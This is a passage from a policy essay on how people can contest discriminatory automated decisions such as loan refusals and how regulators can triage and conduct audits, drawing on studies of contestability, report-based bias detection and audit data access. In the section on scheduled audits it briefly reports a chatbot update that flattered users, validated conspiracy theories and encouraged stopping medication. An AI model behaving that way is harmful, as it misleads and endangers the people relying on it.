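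*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test for any system of challenges, based on whether a person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. For discrimination, the test must also cover whether the person can see that there is something to challenge.

### What 21 people wanted when a system flagged them

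Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked people what help they would want. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays about a system that Amsterdam had designed to detect illegal holiday rentals. When a neighbour or a rental platform reports an address, the system estimates the probability that the rental is illegal, and officials decide whether to investigate. The city had not deployed the system by January 2024, so the participants had to imagine that it had flagged them.

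The researchers chose seven people with low AI literacy, seven with medium and seven with high. Each participant read a made-up news story about the system, then a letter that appeared to come from their own city. The letter gave a first warning, mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and allowed six weeks to object by phone. Participants then saw an information sheet that listed the inputs behind the result, each with a score, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous.

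All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they couldn't tell from the scores. One participant, who said "Don't give me these numbers," asked whether the city was accusing them of renting illegally or only saying there was some probability of it.

Yurrita and colleagues sort the help participants wanted into three kinds. The first was help understanding the decision, through a conversation with an official or advice from a lawyer or an AI expert. The second was support during the challenge itself. Most preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party with both legal and technical knowledge. Several thought people could realistically challenge the system, rather than their own result, only as a group, because a group could compare cases and spot a repeated error. The third was for the city to take responsibility for catching mistakes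 before it sent the letter, which would reduce the need for the other two. A few participants wanted compensation for the time they would spend proving their innocence.

The most important result for audits is that the participants who objected about bias, discrimination and privacy had medium or high AI literacy. Those with low literacy tended to ask whether the decision was correct, whether the city had proof and whether it could legally use AI at all. Only people who had worked on AI fairness questioned how the developers had built the system or weighted its inputs. Each group had only seven people, so this is a tendency at most. But if it holds more widely, a regulator that waits for complaints will learn about discrimination mainly from people who have already read about biased algorithms.

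The study has other limits. Every participant had a university degree, and 16 of the 21 rented out homes in the Netherlands or Spain. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside an interview, and some raised concerns about the system only after reading the sheet. The researchers also kept legally protected traits such as gender out of the scores, which may have made participants less likely to bring up discrimination. I expect a refused borrower to need more help than these participants did, because she doesn't know whether the bank discriminated against her and has no document that would settle the question. Someone accused of illegal renting knows whether they did it and can send in a licence.

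### Contesting on someone else's behalf

Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions made to the Australian government in 2019, when it proposed "contestability" as one of eight principles for AI. Most came from academics and companies, and few from the communities that such systems affect most.

Several submissions proposed class actions, because an AI system is more likely to harm someone as a member of a group than as an individual. Others proposed letting governments, lawyers and other groups contest a decision on a person's behalf. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner would also have let people bring a challenge if an algorithm might affect them in future. That would suit discrimination cases well, since a women's organisation could then challenge a lending system without first finding a woman who had been refused a loan and was willing to contest the refusal. None of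 the submissions described in detail how a person would lodge a challenge.

Experience also supports joint challenges. For four years the Australian government matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically raised "debts", in a scheme now known as Robodebt. By law the government had to prove a debt, but it sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing. Some people won at a tribunal, but the government kept using the system against everyone else and conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action. A tool that helped each recipient write a better appeal would have helped more of them win, but quite possibly without changing the system.

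Representatives need help too. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in US public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford one, about forensic software such as face recognition and DNA analysis. The lawyers relied on technical experts to tell them which records to request and what flaws to look for. They had trouble finding experts who were willing and available, and their offices lacked the money to hire their own. Several said that prosecutors or software companies had withdrawn the software's evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the tool rigorously. That helps the client but leaves the software untested, as happens when a bank quietly grants the loan. Refused borrowers are in a worse position than these defendants because they generally have no right to a lawyer, as defendants in criminal cases do.

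### How a ground generator would work

An applicant who wants to challenge a bank's automated decision may have only a suspicion and perhaps a letter from the bank. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a "ground generator", which is meant to turn this material into a reason for a challenge that the bank has to answer. The challenger brings the ground generator, while the system that makes the decisions also needs a method of explaining them and a method of correcting them. The two sides exchange arguments.

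They illustrate this with a lender whose model follows simple rules. An applicant counts as continuously employed if she has a job and has taken no career breaks, and only continuously employed applicants get a loan. Suppose a woman with a job is refused because she once took parental leave. She can contest the refusal, the reasoning that led from her career break to the refusal, or the rule as it applies to everyone.

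What a loan applicant can argue depends on the explanation she gets. If the lender tells her only that "career breaks" counted against her, she can send evidence about her own break. If it shows her the rule, she can object that the rule penalises everyone who takes parental leave. The lender could then correct the model by making an exception for parental leave.

Leofante and colleagues specify what a ground generator has to deliver but not how to build one. A generator for discrimination cases could plausibly read the bank's explanation and ask the applicant for facts that the bank may lack, such as why she took a career break. It would compare her answers with a list of legal grounds and draft an objection based on indirect discrimination, because women take most parental leave. If the bank replied that career breaks predict default, the tool might suggest asking whether that is true of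 parental leave in particular.

Computational argumentation, the technique they recommend, represents such a dispute as a network of arguments that attack or support one another, and calculates which arguments survive. The objection about parental leave attacks the bank's reason for refusing. Evidence that parents on leave default more often would attack the objection, which would fail unless the applicant could answer that evidence.

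Leofante and colleagues say in this position paper that a complete system would take considerable engineering work. The tool would also depend on explanations that reflect how the model really works. If the bank's explanation leaves out the career break, nothing would prompt the tool to ask about it.

### What the formal definitions add

Freiesleben and colleagues define what it means for a decision to be wrong, which helps to determine what a ground generator should ask for. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose probability of repaying is above 90%, and refuses a woman because its model estimates hers at 88%. If the true probability for people with her recorded details is 93%, the refusal is "epistemically contestable" because the bank has misjudged what its information supports. If the true probability is 85% but she would in fact repay, the refusal is only "normatively contestable". To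 overturn it, she would need evidence that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better job.

In the first situation, the tool should check how other, equally good models would have decided. Say the bank trains 100 of them and 30 would approve her. If she should be approved, 70 models are wrong about her, and if she should be refused, 30 are. So a model picked at random from the set has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her, provided the bank's data about her are accurate. She can't run this check herself, and Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report such disagreement to the people they decide about.

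These definitions take the bank's aims as given, so they don't cover discrimination. Huang and Grote cover it, and they also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. For contestability they require only the first, meaning evidence that shows a serious possibility of error.

A statement such as "if you had been a man, you would have got the loan" would normally meet the lower standard, even if a small pay rise would also have changed the result. To find such statements, someone has to test combinations of characteristics as well as single ones. A model may refuse a black woman, and still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her as a white man. If each characteristic has one alternative value, two characteristics require three tests and five require 31. Huang and Grote suggest letting people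 put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. A ground generator could help by choosing useful questions.

This method can miss indirect discrimination. A bank that doesn't use sex as an input can truthfully answer that changing it makes no difference, even when part-time work or career breaks count against women. Some grounds also depend on facts about one person. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American whom several employers turned down after personality tests. A higher score would have got him an interview, but showing discrimination also required evidence that his bipolar disorder had lowered his score and didn't affect his ability to do the job.

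A ground generator should therefore use the lower standard and make that clear to the applicant. If applicants had to prove discrimination before they could complain, almost none could, because the proof is in the bank's records.

### AI tools that already write appeals

People in the US already use AI to contest health insurance denials. Fight Health Insurance, Claimable and Counterforce Health offer tools that draft an appeal from the insurer's denial and the patient's medical details. Many patients stop when they have to write several pages of argument in the insurer's own terms, and these tools do that writing for them.

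Some of these services advertise high success rates, but such figures don't show that the AI made the difference. KFF found that in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of the prior-approval refusals that people appealed in 2023. Only about 12% of refusals led to an appeal. In a setting like that, a tool could win four in five of its appeals without improving anyone's chances on appeal. Its real benefit might be getting more people to appeal, which a success rate doesn't measure. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of patients who had been refused and compare how many in each half eventually got their treatment.

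Even good results wouldn't easily carry over to discrimination cases. A patient's strongest evidence is usually in her own medical file, and she can compare it with the insurer's criteria. The loan applicant would need to know how the bank treats men with finances like hers. A chatbot can write her a fluent letter accusing the bank of indirect discrimination, but it can't supply the bank's refusal rates. If thousands of people send such letters, the office receiving them will find it harder to pick out those that give a specific ground.

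### Who should build the tools and who should run them

Suárez Ferreira and colleagues would have regulators build the fairness-checking tools, but they do not say who should provide the ground generator. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence, and who should mediate, when the person and the company have opposing interests. The candidates worth comparing are the organisation, the vendor, a public body, and unions or charities.

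In practical terms, the organisation that made the decision is best placed to help. A bank holds the applicant's file, knows its own lending rules and can reach everyone it refuses by putting a link in the refusal. If the cause is a wrongly recorded salary, its own tool could fix the problem the same day. But a bank that builds the ground generator is helping applicants make a case against it. Its lawyers are unlikely to want the tool to suggest that part-time work is a proxy for sex. One of Yurrita and colleagues' participants asked for somebody who was "equally informed but who did not build the system", which rules out the bank. Smaller lenders might struggle even to run an internal review, a burden that Adobe raised in its submission to the Australian government. The organisation may also stop providing support when it replaces the system, though a dispute can last much longer, as the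 Uber drivers found.

A vendor often knows more about the model than its client does. In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit and the phone company acted on the rating. A vendor could also build one tool for all its clients, and might notice the same proxy disadvantaging women at twenty banks. But it has little reason to look, because the banks pay it and a fault in the model would expose it to complaints from all of them. Most applicants have never heard of the vendor, and any support it offered would probably end when its contract did.

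The best argument for having a public body provide this help is an analogy that Suárez Ferreira and colleagues draw with medicine. Patients don't test drugs themselves, because drugs have to meet set standards and prescribers are accountable. A public body could give refused applicants similar protection nationwide, and it has no commercial stake in the answer. However, a regulator with a backlog benefits if fewer people complain, and it would have a conflict of interest if it had to rule on a ground that its own tool had suggested. An equality body is better placed, since its job includes helping victims of discrimination. Having a different body decide the case avoids the conflict, as in Finland, where the ombudsman took up the case against Svea Ekonomi and a separate tribunal decided it.

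Public bodies are less dependable than they look, though. US agencies abandoned most of their work on disparate impact within months of an executive order, and a federal ground generator would probably have stopped suggesting disparate impact as a ground. People may also be unable to find a public service, as the 311 calls showed.

Unions and charities are the only candidates clearly on the applicant's side, and they can combine cases, as the Ligue des droits de l'Homme did for the Uber drivers. A union can help an employee passed over for promotion by software, but people refused loans have no union and rarely know one another. Jin and Salehi found that expertise is scarce. Time is also short, and they cite a survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices in the US had more cases per lawyer than the recommended maximum. A charity's project may end when its grant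 does, and the charity may prefer a test case that could change the law to the quick settlement its client wants.

Equality bodies should build the ground generator, and charities, unions and advice centres should run it. Equality bodies know discrimination law and can keep the list of grounds up to date. An adviser who meets applicants in person can ask about things they didn't think to mention, such as a career break, and will notice when ten people bring in the same refusal from the same bank. Advisers would also help people with low AI literacy, who tended not to raise discrimination by themselves in the Dutch researchers' interviews.

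The organisation would still have to tell each person that software made the decision, give its reasons in a standard format that the ground generator can read, and answer the challenge. The vendor would have to supply the documentation behind those reasons. Otherwise, the ground generator could base a challenge only on the applicant's suspicion.

Many equality bodies are small and would have to hire software engineers under this arrangement, and a hostile government could end the project. Publishing the code would at least let a charity or university continue it. There is no evidence yet that a ground generator works better than a good adviser with a checklist. A country could test this cheaply by offering some refused applicants the tool, some an adviser and some both, and counting how many in each group send a specific complaint to the right office.

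## Deciding which requests lead to an audit

If these tools work, more people will ask for audits, and the office that receives the requests can't examine a bank's software every time. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, already has this problem with ordinary complaints because its funding doesn't grow with their number. Local Government Lawyer's *Rising demand sees ICO consult on changes* reports 39,721 complaints in 2023/24 and 42,881 the year after, with a forecast of 45,000 to 55,000 if the trend continued.

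An office with too many requests could try to audit every case anyway, audit only the cases that look suspicious enough, or pool the requests about one system and audit that system once.

### Every case, the suspicious ones, or one audit for many

A great advantage of auditing every case is that no official has to guess which refusals were discriminatory. People who can't put their suspicion into legal language are also treated the same as people who can. But if 500 women complain about the same lending system, the office would examine the same model 500 times, and the last woman would wait years. Many of those audits would also miss indirect discrimination, because an auditor can't compare groups using a single file.

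A threshold of suspicion directs the money to the strongest cases. But most applicants have no one to compare themselves with and can't see the bank's records, so a demanding threshold favors people who are well informed or lucky, not necessarily those the bank treated worst. Huang and Grote's lower standard, a serious possibility of error, reduces this problem. The office could also treat an evasive answer from the bank as a ground for suspicion, much as Brazil's law treats a claim of trade secrecy.

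Pooling requests makes weak ones useful, because twenty vague suspicions about one system may together justify an audit. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has companies answer consumer complaints one by one. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that began with a pattern in those complaints, although academics have found troubling trends in the same data. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System pay little attention to any single report. They look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and have discovered real side effects this way.

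However, if an audit requires several complaints, the first person to complain may wait for others that never come. Someone whose bank recorded the wrong salary needs a correction now, even if the bank made no mistake about anyone else.

The ICO's new framework, published in July 2026, uses both a threshold and pooling. According to MLex's *Data complaints affecting children, large groups prioritized in new UK framework* (2026), the ICO will prioritise complaints that involve serious harm, people who need extra support or large numbers of people. It will also review any organisation that attracts 12 complaints in a month, though reaching 12 doesn't automatically lead to action. *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints* (Boguslawski and Figueiredo, 2026) adds that case officers can archive lower-risk complaints more freely, but that the ICO will still assess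 and record every one. An archived complaint can therefore count towards a pattern later.

A fixed number is a poor test for discrimination, though. A bank with a million applicants will probably reach 12 complaints a month even if its system is fair, while a small lender with a terrible system may never reach 12. Counting by organisation also misses shared software. If twenty banks use one vendor's model and each receives three complaints a month about it, the model draws 60 complaints a month but no bank reaches the limit. The office should therefore pool requests about discrimination by system, which requires finding out who built each one.

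### From the request to a reasoned decision

It makes sense for an applicant to complain to the bank before asking the office for an audit, because the bank can fix simple mistakes and its reply gives the office a stated reason to examine. Data protection complaints in the UK follow a similar order. Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework* explains that people have a new right to complain to the organisation, which must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and respond without undue delay. They can go to the ICO if the answer is unsatisfactory. When the office receives a request for an audit, it should begin by confirming that software made or largely determined the decision, identifying the system and its version, and checking with the applicant that the bank's data about her are right.

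Next it sorts the claim, since different claims call for different checks.

| Claim | Example | First check | What would justify an audit of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The bank recorded a salary of €2,100 instead of €3,100 | Correct the figure and rerun the application | The same error in other people's files |
| Direct discrimination | The system takes points off for being a woman | Rerun the application with only her sex changed | A worse score or result for a woman |
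| Indirect discrimination | The system takes points off for part-time work | Compare refusal rates for men and women | A gap that the bank hasn't justified |
| Unsuitable system | A model built on employees' records assesses a freelancer | Ask for evidence that it works for freelancers | No such evidence |

The applicant shouldn't have to do this sorting. "They turned me down because I'm a woman" could describe direct or indirect discrimination, and she has no way of knowing which. A claim can also belong in two rows. If the bank's software misreads payslips after maternity leave, the data are wrong and the error affects almost only women. An office that only corrected her salary figure would miss the effect on other women.

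The third step is to search for similar requests about the same system, including closed ones and those where the bank quietly granted the loan. Otherwise, a bank could hide a pattern by settling with everyone who complains.

The office can then close the case with a correction, test that one decision, hold the request in a pool, start a full audit or refuse. If it pools the request, it should set a date by which it will decide even if nobody else comes forward, because delay is a real danger. According to Computer Weekly, critics accused the ICO in April 2026 of delaying its decision on whether to investigate the Home Office's electronic visa system. Whatever it decides, the office should write to tell the applicant how it classified her claim, how many similar requests it found and what further evidence would change its decision.

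She should be able to appeal a refusal to audit if the office:

- ignored evidence or got the facts wrong;
- put the claim in the wrong category, for instance by changing only her sex on the application when her complaint was about part-time work;
- demanded proof of discrimination where a serious possibility should have been enough;
- didn't look for similar requests, or let its own deadline pass.

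Disagreement with the office's priorities shouldn't by itself be grounds for an appeal, or appeals would determine how the office spends its budget. The office should reopen a refused case without an appeal if it receives new requests about the same system. Someone outside the office has to hear the appeals. The GDPR allows people to go to court, but few will do so over a refused loan, so a tribunal with a simple written procedure would be more useful.

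### How separate reports reveal a pattern

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an office could detect discrimination from reports alone. The office needs to know which groups each person who files a report belongs to, and each group's share of everyone who applied. If women make up 40% of a bank's loan applicants but send 60% of the reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of 1.5.

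The office chooses a factor, β, in advance and looks for any group whose share of the reports is more than β times its share of the applicants. If β is 1.25 and women are 40% of the applicants, women would have to send more than 50% of the reports to meet this test.

Reports arrive one at a time, and the office wants to know about a problem as early as possible. An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If staff repeat it after every report, the chance of a false alarm grows with each test.

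The best of the methods that Dai and colleagues tried treats the test as a series of bets. The office starts with an imaginary €1 and bets, before each report, that it will come from a woman. In the example above, a moderate bet would multiply the money by 1.25 when a woman reports and by 0.75 when a man does. If women send half of the reports or fewer, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches €10 is at most one in ten. If it does reach €10, the office has good evidence that women are above the cutoff, no matter how often it has checked.

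To watch several groups, the office runs a separate bet on each and raises the target. With 29 groups and an overall false-alarm risk of 10%, a bet must reach €290. If women sent three-quarters of the reports, the money in this example would grow by about 10% per report and pass €290 after about 60. (The real algorithm also adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in, which usually makes it faster.)

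This shows only that women report more, perhaps because they are more willing to complain. To infer harm, the office has to assume a limit on how much reporting differs between groups. Suppose women send at most 1.25 times as many reports per actual harm as applicants in general. If they are overrepresented by a factor of at least 1.75, they suffer harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average applicant. The office can't tell from the reports whether 1.25 is the right limit. The basic version also assumes that reports are independent of one another, which wouldn't be true in an organised campaign, although Dai and colleagues say other models of reporting can be used.

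Dai and colleagues first tried the method on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. The betting test singled out men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports (by 23 March 2021) and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports (by 8 May). Only later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis. In 2021 somebody had to suspect it first, and they did so because of doctors' accounts of individual patients.

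Their second experiment is closer to the loan applicant's problem, but its reports are simulated. They took 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants from three of the largest US lenders and formed 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The simulation used three patterns of reporting. In the first, the refused applicants with the healthiest finances were the most likely to report. In the second, everyone who was refused reported. In the third, the refused applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to report.

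With β at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638, 519 and 403 reports respectively. On average, the first group it flagged suffered these refusals at 1.65 to 1.70 times the overall rate. Raising β to 1.8 increased the average wait to between 4,629 and 16,425 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and testing again at higher ones, which is statistically valid.

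These results are encouraging, but the guarantee behind them is weak. When the applicants with the worst finances reported most, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average. By the formula above, an alarm at β = 1.8 then guarantees only that a group suffers harm at a rate at least 1.8 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.67, times the average, which is not evidence of a disadvantage. The flagged groups were in fact worse off, but only someone with the full data could know that. Lenders also consider factors other than debt ratios, so even a real excess of refusals among people with healthy ratios may have a lawful explanation.

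An alarm is therefore enough to justify an audit, though it is weak grounds for fining a bank. Some audits should also start without one. Collecting hundreds of reports might be realistic for three giant lenders, but New York's department received only two complaints about hiring tools. If two groups are equally overrepresented, the test tends to flag the larger one first, so members of small minorities wait longest. A single strong case, such as that of the woman who got an interview at iTutorGroup by changing her date of birth, should be enough to start an investigation.

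VAERS reports don't record race or ethnicity, so Dai and colleagues couldn't include either in their tests. An audit office will have the same limitation unless its request form asks applicants for such details, at least as an option.

### Requests and scheduled audits

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four UK regulators, suggests that regulators could advise on whether audits should happen before a system goes live, at regular intervals or after someone raises a concern about harm. Audits prompted by a concern can catch problems that nobody had anticipated. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot validate conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI hadn't found the problem in advance, but users complained loudly online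 and the company withdrew the update about a week later.

But a chatbot that flatters everybody is unusually easy to notice. According to the same paper, many faults affect only a small group and would never attract attention on social media. A woman whose application loses points for part-time work sees only a refusal and can't tell it from a fair one.

People who complain are also a skewed sample of those affected. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, observe that mainly journalists and insiders make effective use of the right to request one's own data, because it takes so much time and persistence. Sellers of a rival system could organise false reports. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, rightly insist that a lack of challenges doesn't show that a system is acceptable.

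A scheduled audit doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion and includes the people who stayed silent, but it measures only what its designers chose. Requests can show what else to measure. If several mention career breaks, the next scheduled audit can examine them. A scheduled audit can also reveal who isn't complaining. If it finds that women over fifty fare worst, yet they have sent almost no requests, the office knows that their reports understate the harm. It can then lower the threshold for them or pay an advice centre to reach them. The office also gets an estimate of the ratio of reports to harms, which it would otherwise have to assume when using Dai and colleagues' method.

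### Whether the individual needs a right at all

Even if scheduled audits cover everyone, there is a case for keeping part of the budget for audits that individuals request. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that rules for whole systems, which dominated US proposals at the time, are not enough. They want individuals to also have a right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They model this right on due process, the principle that a person gets a fair chance to challenge a decision that seriously affects her. On this view, the bank owes the loan applicant an answer even if its system treats women fairly on average, because it may still have treated her improperly.

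Kaminski and Urban classify ways of contesting a decision along two axes, from precise rules to general standards and from procedure to substantive rights. A procedural rule might give an office 30 days to answer a request, while a procedural standard would require an answer within a reasonable time. A substantive right would determine when the applicant must win, for example by entitling her to an audit whenever changing her sex changes the result. The GDPR's duty to investigate a complaint "to the extent appropriate" is a procedural standard, which helps explain why a complainant can count on so little.

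Kaminski gives a further reason in *Binary Governance*. When regulators and companies work out the rules together and the public has little say, individual rights can help make the process legitimate.

Edwards and Veale argue against relying on individual rights, which put the work on the people least able to do it. Separate challenges can miss bias that is visible only across all of a system's users, and the remedy often arrives too late for the person who sought it. Worst of all, a right that hardly anyone can use creates the illusion that the problem has been solved, which they call the "transparency fallacy". Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* objects to one common form of the right, the appeal to a human, because adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes.

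These objections are strong against a right to an explanation or a human review of one file, but weaker against a request that can trigger an audit of the whole system, because the auditor compares groups. Edwards and Veale themselves leave room for individual rights and want organisations to carry more of the burden. The GDPR lets EU countries allow non-profits to complain without any individual's instruction, and the UK lets designated consumer groups bring "super-complaints" on behalf of everyone they think a practice affects.

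Combining requests with scheduled audits addresses most of both arguments, but only if a finding also applies to people who never complained. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest that one representative challenge could require an organisation to redo its decisions for a whole group, and that enough individual challenges could trigger a new risk assessment or even the withdrawal of the system. Without something like the group-wide review, an audit might get the loan for the woman who asked but leave the other refusals in place.

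The combination also has to work when the office is short of staff. An office that ranks work by the number of people affected, as the ICO now partly does, will tend to leave single applicants until last, so it should reserve some of its time for individual cases. This time matters most where few decisions are made. An employer with thirty applicants a year will never generate enough reports for Dai and colleagues' test, and a yearly audit of its decisions would cover too few to compare, so its rejected candidates can get an answer only if someone examines their own cases.

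## Getting the records and access to the system

When the office decides to audit the bank, almost all the evidence is on the bank's computers or its vendor's. To examine the loan applicant's refusal and the system behind it, the auditor needs:

- her inputs, score and result, as the system recorded them;
- the version of the system that decided, with the cut-off score that applied that day;
- the decisions on other applicants, and their inputs;
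- the protected characteristics of all these people;
- a way to submit test applications.

The version matters because the bank may have repaired the system since refusing her. A test of today's system could then miss discrimination that occurred last spring.

### What each level of access can show

Few auditors get everything on this list, so they have to know which questions they can answer with what they have.

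| Level of access | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: results for each group | Whether the bank refuses women more often than men | Which input causes the gap, and whether the bank can justify it |
| Outcome data: results, plus what happened later, such as repayment | Whether the system misjudges women more often than men | Whether the people it refused would have repaid, since they never got the loan |
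| Test queries | Whether changing an input changes the result | How many real applicants the problem affects, unless the auditor also has their data |
| Code and training data | Which inputs the developers chose, and whether the system learned from biased past decisions | How staff used the score, and whether this version made the decision |

Even limited access to a system can support a legal case. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into the tax administration's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The institute could not query the system or see the inputs. It had only tables counting the system's right and wrong predictions for each group, but the comparison between groups served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

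Auditors can learn less from source code than people expect. If a system learned from data, its code mostly describes how it learned, while what it learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts. In 2023 the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net could not query the fraud detection system of the country's family benefits fund and had no data on real families, so it rebuilt the model from what it knew of the design and ran invented households through the copy. This method can show which kinds of household get high scores, but not how many real families the fund flagged.

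### What happens to cases without evidence

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, and records whether the challengers obtained evidence about the system and whether they succeeded. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Challengers with at least some evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%), while those with none succeeded in one of 11 (9%). That one case, about people locked out of benefits in California, succeeded because of public outcry and pressure from legislators.

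These figures don't mean that evidence would raise a person's chances from 9% to 93%. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a judge may be more willing to order disclosure in a case that already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges both problems. His search also favoured successes, because one of his sources was regulators' published enforcement actions, including formal findings and settlements above $50,000. A regulator that publishes a finding has usually obtained evidence and won.

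Stewart coded every case himself. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he gave 47 the same rating for access, which shows that he was consistent but not that anyone else would agree. His rule for borderline cases is a particular problem. He recorded partial access if the challengers could state a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claim was vague. People with strong cases find it easier to state specific, testable claims, so his measure of access partly measures the strength of the case.

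The group without evidence is also very small. One more win would have doubled its success rate to 18%, and Stewart's tables are inconsistent about whether it contains 11 or 13 resolved cases. Another 17 cases without evidence and 31 with evidence were still open. If all 17 succeeded and all 31 failed, the success rates would be 64% without evidence and 72% with it. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on undecided cases.

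The study is more useful for showing where challenges fail. Among people with evidence, between 92% and 94% succeeded, whether the organisation had explained its decision well, badly or not at all. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. Four cases prove little, but they fit the complaint that an applicant who is told "insufficient credit history" cannot check it.

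Evidence doesn't help challengers if the law doesn't recognise their claim. Six challengers had full access and still lost because Section 230, a US statute, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Since the CFPB's rule change, an American with perfect evidence of indirect discrimination in personal loans faces a similar obstacle.

### A right to probe the system

Stewart proposes a right to test the system before anyone sues, which he calls counterfactual interrogation. A person would have 30 days after a refusal to request access to a test copy. She could submit up to 50 changed versions of her application and would receive a score, a confidence interval and her percentile rank among applicants for each. She wouldn't see the code, the training data or anyone else's file. The organisation would have to run the tests on the version it used to refuse her.

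She could appeal if a change that ought to be irrelevant:

- reversed the decision;
- moved her by more than 15 percentile points;
- moved her by more than 5 points when she was within 10 points of the cut-off;
- formed part of a set of at least three changes whose effects matched a known pattern of discrimination.

In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer named Maria applies for a job and scores 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. The result would give her grounds for appeal, but an adjudicator would still have to decide whether the difference amounts to discrimination.

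Fifty queries is a sensible compromise between the unlimited testing that Suárez Ferreira and colleagues demand and no testing at all. Stewart estimates that a standard set of tests for protected characteristics would take 10 to 15 queries. Trying every combination of five characteristics, as Huang and Grote describe, takes 31, though six would take 63. The thresholds are less convincing, because an applicant near the cut-off could trigger an appeal with a shift barely larger than noise. Stewart estimates from informal testing that rewording an application without changing its meaning typically moves its score by 2 to 5 percentile points.

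The right is designed for individuals, who would often need an adviser to choose the changes. To find out whether the bank refuses women more often than men, an auditor needs thousands of real applications, and variations on Maria's can't replace them, however many there are.

### What auditors miss when the data are incomplete

Zaccour and colleagues at Oxford ran simulations to measure how much incomplete data distort an audit. They trained one model to predict reoffending, using records of about 25,800 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict which of about 221,700 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They audited each model for racial bias with good data, then degraded the data and repeated the audits.

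Small samples sometimes reversed the direction of the measured bias. In one setting, the parole model labelled black people as future reoffenders more often than white people, by 7 percentage points. An auditor would have reported a slight bias against white people from over 10% of samples of 1,000 records and from 25% of samples of 500.

Missing inputs are more dangerous because the auditor may not notice them. If she receives applicants' data and runs the model herself, she needs every important input the model uses. The health insurance audit became unreliable after the researchers removed only two or three of the least important inputs, and the parole audit after they removed five to seven. When a model was strongly biased, missing inputs made it look fairer than it was.

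An auditor with a complete list of inputs can spot the gap. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that companies publish such a list for every algorithm they use to manage workers, with the source and importance of each input. Where collective agreements exist, it also recommends that workers have access to meaningful information about the algorithms, in confidence if necessary. A bank could give an auditor the same kind of list without revealing its formula.

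Gaps within the records also matter. Zaccour and colleagues deleted 1% of the values of the five most important inputs, but only for the disadvantaged group. On average, just 72% of the resulting estimates fell within the range calculated from the full data. That is a strict test, since an estimate can fall outside the range and still lead to the right conclusion.

Banks may offer synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, to protect their customers' privacy. An auditor should refuse such data. In tests of four synthetic data generators, fewer than 1% of the estimates from any generator fell within the correct range when the model was strongly biased. One generator, PrivBayes, produced data that made every model look fair.

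Adding a little random noise to group totals worked much better. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to work out anything about one person from the published figures. With more than 5,000 people, the totals remained reliable under strong privacy protection, but with 1,000 they were reliable only with weaker protection. Privacy is therefore a poor reason for a large bank to withhold its refusal rates, although totals can't explain why women fare worse.

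If the organisation won't reveal its decisions or allow queries, an auditor with suitable data can train a replica of the model. In the parole study, this approach required about 160% more data for similar reliability, and accurate knowledge of the model's type and settings. An organisation that refuses all cooperation is unlikely to supply the data or those details.

Real audits will probably be harder than these simulations. The researchers knew everyone's race, examined only yes-or-no predictions and introduced one fault at a time. They created the strongly biased cases by changing the recorded race of many people in the data.

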